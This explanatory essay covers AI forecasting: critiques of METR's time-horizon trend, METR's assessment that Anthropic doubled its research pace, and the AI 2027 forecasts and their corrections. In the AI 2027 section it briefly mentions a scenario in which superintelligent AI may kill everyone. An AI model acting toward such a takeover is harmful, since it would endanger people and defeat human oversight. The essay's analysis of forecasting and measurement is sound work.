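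According to Faisal, most of the human times in METR's November suite are estimates. Timing people on long tasks instead would be expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 14,400 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost over $2 million, and failed attempts would add to the cost. For tasks that take a work-year, delay is a worse problem. If the horizon doubled every 105 days, it would grow elevenfold while someone completed one of these tasks.

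Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects estimates of the time horizons much more than estimates of their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with uncertain human times instead of fixed ones, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would understate the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones and affect the trend.

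Measuring task difficulty by human time may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and finds that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the reasoning model o1 in late 2024, so part of the acceleration may come from the way difficulty is measured. This can't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast well above 30 minutes.

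### Clean tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely involve scarce resources or other agents, and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample.

METR concedes much of the criticism about realism but defends the trend. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. Even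 if every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would delay a given milestone by only 23 months at the old rate, or about a year at a doubling time of 105 days.

That defence works only if the gap between tests and real work stays about the same size. The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks it is growing. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on the work that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. According to Faisal's summary, the real-work horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

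OpenAI's own figures point both ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for its agents on real research tasks:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, faster than METR's old trend. The same curves give 80% horizons of about 13 and 16 minutes, so reliable performance barely improved. These numbers are rough because they rest on two points each and the 80% values lie well outside the bands, but the October value matches Naam's. The calculation also suggests why the two sides disagree. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's tasks, while agents at OpenAI became much more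 capable of long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. Their success also depended on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

METR has started to test messier work directly. In its November update, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its research. According to Faisal, staff judged no model's work good enough, but Opus 5.5 came close, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

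METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", a measure that does not depend on passing or failing a task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget and people are cheaper above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimate of what people spend is very uncertain, partly because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

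## The 2026 measurement of faster AI research at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how fast the company was improving its unreleased models, because tests of released models can't show this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

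Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how staff used AI. The benchmark scores included those of three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

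Few people had forecast a doubling. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR had doubts because research gets harder as it advances and progress has depended heavily on growing compute. A company whose compute was not growing any faster would need a remarkable increase in something else to speed up.

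### From test scores to a pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress at its old pace in one year. The ratio is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index.

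The estimate also depends on how the scores are analysed, and METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

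The estimated speed-up also depends on where the analyst puts the break. *Over eight months of progress in two*, which covers the earlier model Mythos Preview, gives speed-ups from 1.86 to 4.28 for different break dates. Including the unreleased models also changed the result. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

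A year of data is consistent with a one-off gain as well as a faster trend. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier flagships, the Opus series, and the extra size may have raised scores once without changing the pace afterwards. The three invented histories below all start from a rate of 15 points a year and gain 29 points in the first year.

| What happened | First year | Second year | Total |
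|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 14 points, then the old rate | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| One-off gain of 5 points and a rate of 24 a year | 29 | 24 | 53 |
| A rate of 29 a year | 29 | 29 | 58 |

After replotting METR's graph, dprkay favours a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. The combination would still be a large acceleration, but anyone who extrapolated the full factor of 1.9 would count part of the one-time jump again every year.

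### From a pace to a cause

METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1, the new one is 1.9, and the acceleration is the extra 0.9. AI's share of it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the pace with AI's contribution alone would be:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

(This is unrelated to the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, an earlier estimate of the whole speed-up.) The calculation assumes that the contributions add. The other causes alone would give a pace of 1.18, so if AI multiplies that pace instead, its factor is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

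Both inputs are uncertain, and together they allow very different conclusions:

| Overall pace | AI causes 50% of the acceleration | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

The attribution to AI is the weakest step because nobody can observe how Anthropic's research would have gone that year without AI, so METR had to estimate it. METR could confidently rule out one other explanation, that training compute had started to grow faster. Anthropic's later disclosures are consistent with this. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

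Even with compute growth ruled out, better training methods, more staff or a few good ideas could have raised the pace instead of AI or alongside it, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. AI was certainly not running the research then. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR's case depends mainly on people working faster with AI's help, which could have started earlier and is harder to measure.

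The blogger nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models also had one acceleration of similar size, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

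There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can have an effect of this size. In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared index scores with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家 lists some of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
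|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's scores rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. At Anthropic's old rate, a rise that large would take about a year and a half.

METR partly allows for nostalgebraist's explanation, since it believes AI's share of the acceleration has grown over time. If so, the original boost must have weakened as AI's help replaced it. But OpenAI's faster trend after 2024 stayed roughly straight, which suggests that a boost from reinforcement learning can last on its own. A second acceleration at Anthropic, or a new one at OpenAI as its researchers rely more on agents, would support METR's view better than another year at the present pace.

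### Why a twelvefold uplift can mean a doubling

Another approach is to ask researchers to estimate their uplift, the factor by which AI raises their output. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model reported an average uplift of about 12. A few months earlier, the figure for Mythos 5 had been about half that. In late 2025, heavy users of Opus 4.5 had reported a median of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread by Hjalmar Wijk in *wunan's Shortform*. Wijk suspected that even those numbers were inflated.

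METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and broad questions, and warned that people find it difficult to give calibrated answers about their own productivity.

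That warning came from METR's own experience. In its 2025 trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results:

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
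| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers used tools from early 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so their slowdown is not a good estimate of AI's effect now. The gap between their perceived and measured speed is more relevant. Someone who takes 1.19 hours over a task but believes it took 0.8 has overestimated their speed by about half. Correcting the reports of a twelvefold uplift by the same proportion would still leave an eightfold uplift, though there is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same size.

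Repeating the trial has become harder. METR's 2026 follow-up had selection problems because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no effect.

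Counting code doesn't rely on opinions or volunteers, but it measures only quantity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is probably worth little, since people write more code when it takes less effort. Even if every line were as useful as before, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding would be only about 1.8 times as productive, because the old day's work would now take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56 of a day.

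Self-reports can overstate time savings in the same way. A researcher might ask an agent for charts that would have taken two weeks to make by hand and report two weeks saved, even though they would have skipped the charts without AI.

Even a genuine twelvefold uplift would shrink on its way to the company's rate of progress, because experiments need chips as well as people. If labour and computing power have equal weight, and σ, the ease of replacing one with the other, is 1, then twelve times the labour on the same chips raises research effort by √12, or about 3.5 times. That speeds up only software. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and hardware continues at its old rate, overall progress becomes:

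0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 ≈ 2.2 times as fast

This is one way to reconcile the employees' report of 12 with METR's measurement of 2. It doesn't confirm that the two agree, because a slightly different weight for computing power would give another answer, and few employees had the strongest model for most of the year METR measured. The same arithmetic makes the measured doubling more impressive, since with hardware growing no faster, software must improve 2.8 times as fast as before for the overall pace to reach 1.9 times its earlier rate.

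### A slow baseline and tidy tasks

Part of the doubling could reflect unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, a possibility METR acknowledges. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, its current rate of 29 is only 1.45 times as fast, close to the estimate that includes other developers' models. This objection matters less for a forecast of next year than for the claim that AI has transformed the research, because the forecast depends mostly on the current rate, which a different baseline doesn't change.

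AECI also relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani's article for the Associated Press, reports METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Much AI research is easy to check, since researchers can measure whether a training run reaches a given score with less compute. Faster progress on such tasks could therefore speed up research even if models remained poor at other work.

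METR studied only one company, so its result can't be generalized to the whole industry. OpenAI has also published evidence. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi interprets them as showing little progress in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then rapid improvement, which he takes as further evidence of acceleration. Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Either way, the data don't show how much of the improvement AI caused.

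METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding is also weak evidence about a full software explosion, in which AI would multiply research labour far more than it has so far.

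### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) defines it as as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not be enough to meet it. The baseline reflects both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

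In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a true factor above 2 plausible but thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

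On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its new Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold. The policy allows both judgements because the threshold can depend on the expected pace across several models.

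Anthropic chose to rely on expectations partly because benchmark scores arrive late. By the time several models show a faster trend, researchers have already done the work that produced it. The company also admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards, despite having all its own data.

Kaplan's article in December extended the published record to unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model reportedly scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Its score fits continued acceleration, but one new model isn't enough to distinguish a faster trend from another jump.

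### Evidence outside forecasters can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including detailed findings on bottlenecks and forecasts of how future models would score. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

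Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is serious, but it means the redactions are heaviest on the causes of the acceleration, the part of METR's argument that most needs outside scrutiny.

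A forecaster can still use the assessment as the opinion of well-informed people whom Anthropic didn't pay, but it should count for less than a measurement that others can repeat. Several commentators who cite the doubling rely on the same report, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. The 80% attribution came from weighing evidence that outsiders can't see, so they can't recalculate it if they disagree with METR about, say, the effect of reinforcement learning.

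Public data were slow to show the change. Several months after the break METR later identified, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. That conclusion was reasonable given the public evidence in spring 2026, when outside estimates put the newest Anthropic model on the existing trend.

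New models should make the pace easier to judge. If scores keep rising by 29 points a year, after six months they will be about seven points higher than they would have been at the old rate of 15 points a year. That difference is several times the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay found between early and later versions of what seem to be the same models. The cause will be harder to establish, because a lasting boost from reinforcement learning could produce the same scores as help from AI.

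## AI 2027 and its revised forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for automated AI research to 2027, the year in the title of its best-known work. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Whether the AI then kills everyone in the story depends on government policy. *AI 2027* came with five research appendices and simulation code, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Over the next nineteen months, the group pushed its forecast dates back by years, then moved them earlier in three steps.

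### What the 2025 forecast assumed

The story's first big milestone is the superhuman coder, which arrives in early 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as AI that would let a leading AI company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition does not require the agents to choose which experiments to run.

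The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon, at 80% success, until it is long enough for a superhuman coder.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| 80% interval for the horizon needed | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 work-years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
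| Chance that doubling times shrink | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they lengthen | 10% | 10% |

Lifland requires a time horizon of ten years on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and METR's testers are slower than a company's best engineers. On real tasks timed by the best engineers, a horizon of six months would be enough. The method then adds about four months to the forecast for making the AI cheap and fast, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release.

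### Why shrinking doublings dominate the answer

In the model's scenarios where doubling times shrink, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total.

| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 7 | 28 months | 20.9 months |
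| 14 | 56 months | 30.8 months |
| 28 | 112 months | 37.9 months |
| Infinitely many | Never complete | 40 months |

Seven doublings therefore take 21 months instead of 28, and the next seven take only ten. The limit is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, so the forecast's own 4.5 months give a singularity 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. Every finite threshold falls before that date, and the choice of threshold hardly matters:

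| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This puts their dates more than two years apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart if it shrinks.

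Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting doubling times to shrink. METR's trend had been faster since 2024, and long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. For example, going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects.

### From a benchmark to a company's real work

The second method, which the authors preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. It first forecasts when AI will match the best people on those tasks, probably around 2026. It then lists the remaining gaps between that achievement and a superhuman coder, and estimates how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

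| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

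FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the appendix, accepted the list but thought the gaps were larger. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* argues that an AI could score highly on eight-hour tasks of about 500 lines of code in a controlled environment and still be far from replacing a company's engineers. FutureSearch disagreed most about feedback. Agents in RE-Bench can see how well they are doing, while engineers often have to work out what success would look like.

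A critic in the discussion *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method, arguing that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires and tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. Chess, for example, once looked like a test of general intelligence. A respondent answered that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal, but agreed that the precedent deserved attention. The row for overlooked gaps allows for some surprises, but nobody could estimate the size of that allowance from data.

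The gaps in the table would take fewer calendar months than listed, because the simulation assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own development. For each simulated day, it averages the speed of algorithmic progress, which AI can raise, with the growth of computing power, which it can't. If AI tripled algorithmic progress, overall progress would double, and a twelve-month gap would take six months. When the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, switched the speed-up off, Lifland's median moved four years later.

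Each forecaster finally adjusted the results by judgement for influences outside the models. The brackets show 80% intervals.

| Superhuman coder arrives | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

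All of these dates assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or companies.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and argued that the shape of the curve, with its shrinking doubling times, largely determined the forecast. Even a horizon of one nanosecond in 2025 would have become infinite on the same date. The model also used the 10% figure with no uncertainty, although few inputs mattered more.

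A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, 60 billion times lower. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the runs with constant doubling times depend on the starting point. The test undermines the 40–45% of the forecast that used shrinking doubling times, and any argument that relies on the peak of the distribution, but it doesn't show that the whole forecast ignored its data.

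titotal also found that the median curves fitted past horizons poorly. When run backwards, the research speed-up implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain in algorithmic progress from AI tools was 3–30%. Even a good fit would have settled little. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and could barely tell them apart on past data. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other reached a few months.

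Later data have not separated the forecast's two main branches either. Starting from 15 minutes and leaving out the research speed-up, fourteen months of growth give:

- 2.2 hours if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months
- 2.9 hours if each doubling is 10% shorter

METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview in spring 2026, about fourteen months after the model that set the forecast's starting point. Both branches of the forecast were fairly accurate, given the error in measuring a single model. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started a new, faster trend. This explains the recent data more simply than doubling times that shrink forever, though it doesn't rule them out.

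Other objections concerned the presentation. A good part of the appendix was about fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used the result. It used each forecaster's own guess for when AI would match the best people, and Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's whole 80% interval. (titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the guesses in a table.) The graph that the group circulated to illustrate its forecast did not come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier instead of 10%, and Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the simulations.

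### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The bad fit to past research speeds came largely from a bug, and fixing it delayed Lifland's median in the time horizon method by nine months. Together, the corrections moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project also admitted that the corrected curve with shrinking doubling times fitted the past well partly by luck, since it had never run the model backwards before publishing it.

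The AI 2027 forecasters kept the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and said in their reply that they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that doublings must get faster at some point, if such an AI is possible. It doesn't justify making each doubling 10% shorter than the last, or having the shortening begin in 2025. The infinite horizon also depends on scoring AI relative to people, whereas METR counts the share of tasks completed.

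In May 2025, Lifland acknowledged some of this in a revised model that made the 10% uncertain and let shrinkage start later in many runs. titotal thought this made less sense than the earlier version, because the recent speed-up in METR's data could not support a delayed start.

The authors also answered the broader objection that nobody should base life decisions on such a model, replying that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school assumes something about when AI will transform the profession, even without putting a number on it. An explicit model with known faults at least lets others correct it, as titotal did. But most readers who saw the original dates never saw the correction, which moved them by more than two years.

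### How a modal year became a prediction

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. They kept the 2027 date because it was still the year he considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and 2027 was never the group's shared median. The post suggested treating the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

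AI 2027 gave the public a year in its title, a detailed plot and a good deal of modelling. Some newspapers took 2027 as the group's prediction, then reported a retreat when the next model gave later dates. Some of the authors' own publicity encouraged this reading. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write the story, called the unrepresentative graph "AI 2027's prediction".

A story is also a poor way to present a probability distribution. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, Lifland said the aim was to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that vaguer stories are more likely to be true. Choosing the most likely next event at every step can also produce a story that ends earlier than the most likely overall date. Suppose two stages must happen one after the other, and each independently has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30%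 chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. A story that uses the most likely length for each stage takes two years, but the most likely total is four.

| Total time | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% |
| 3 years | 24% |
| 4 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 18% |
| 6 years | 9% |

A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage gets a two-year story, but the most likely total is four years. This gap may have been small for AI 2027, which its authors said was close to most of their modes when they published it. The same gap will appear in any long scenario in which each stage is more likely to overrun than to finish early.

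### Later, then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Its forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the earlier model's, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then.

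| Revision | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April revision. METR had released its revised tasks, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

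A simplified calculation shows how much each change mattered. Suppose the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at a constant rate:

| Assumptions | Time to AC |
|---|---|
| Three work-years needed, 5.5 months per doubling | 66 months |
| Three work-years needed, 4 months per doubling | 48 months |
| One work-year needed, 4 months per doubling | 42 months |

The new doubling time, which was based on measurements, accounts for 18 of the 24 months. The lower threshold, which was based on an impression of one model, accounts for the other six. Neither change was unreasonable, but only the first is easy for an outsider to check.

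In August, Lifland and colleagues added two methods that don't need a time horizon threshold. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises the productivity of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for AC at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier because growth can speed up in the full model.

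Most of the evidence for the doubling time came from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff probably exaggerate, but if they always report three times the true gain, the doubling time is unaffected and only the starting point is wrong. Correcting it would add 1.6 doublings, or about eight months. Exaggeration that grows as people become more excited about AI would be a bigger problem, because it would look like faster growth.

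The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guessed how much a company would earn when it reached AC. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time horizon methods gave similar dates. The authors found this mildly encouraging but said they might have been biased towards confirming what they already believed. The agreement is also weaker evidence because Kokotajlo chose all the thresholds.

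In August, the group also changed how it defined its forecasts. It had never settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, and some members had assumed that they did not. From then on, every forecast assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. Part of any difference from earlier dates could therefore come from the new definition rather than new evidence.

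### The forecast of November 2026

The November revision concerns two milestones beyond AC. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could replace a company's best human researchers, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest SAR forecast, with a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030.

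The biggest single reason was METR's finding at Anthropic, from which the group inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group tried several ways of turning the new figure into a date:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
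| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth of uplift for each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. It matters because a company with automated coders would still need people to decide what to build. The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence is about a year away if software can keep improving itself without extra hardware.

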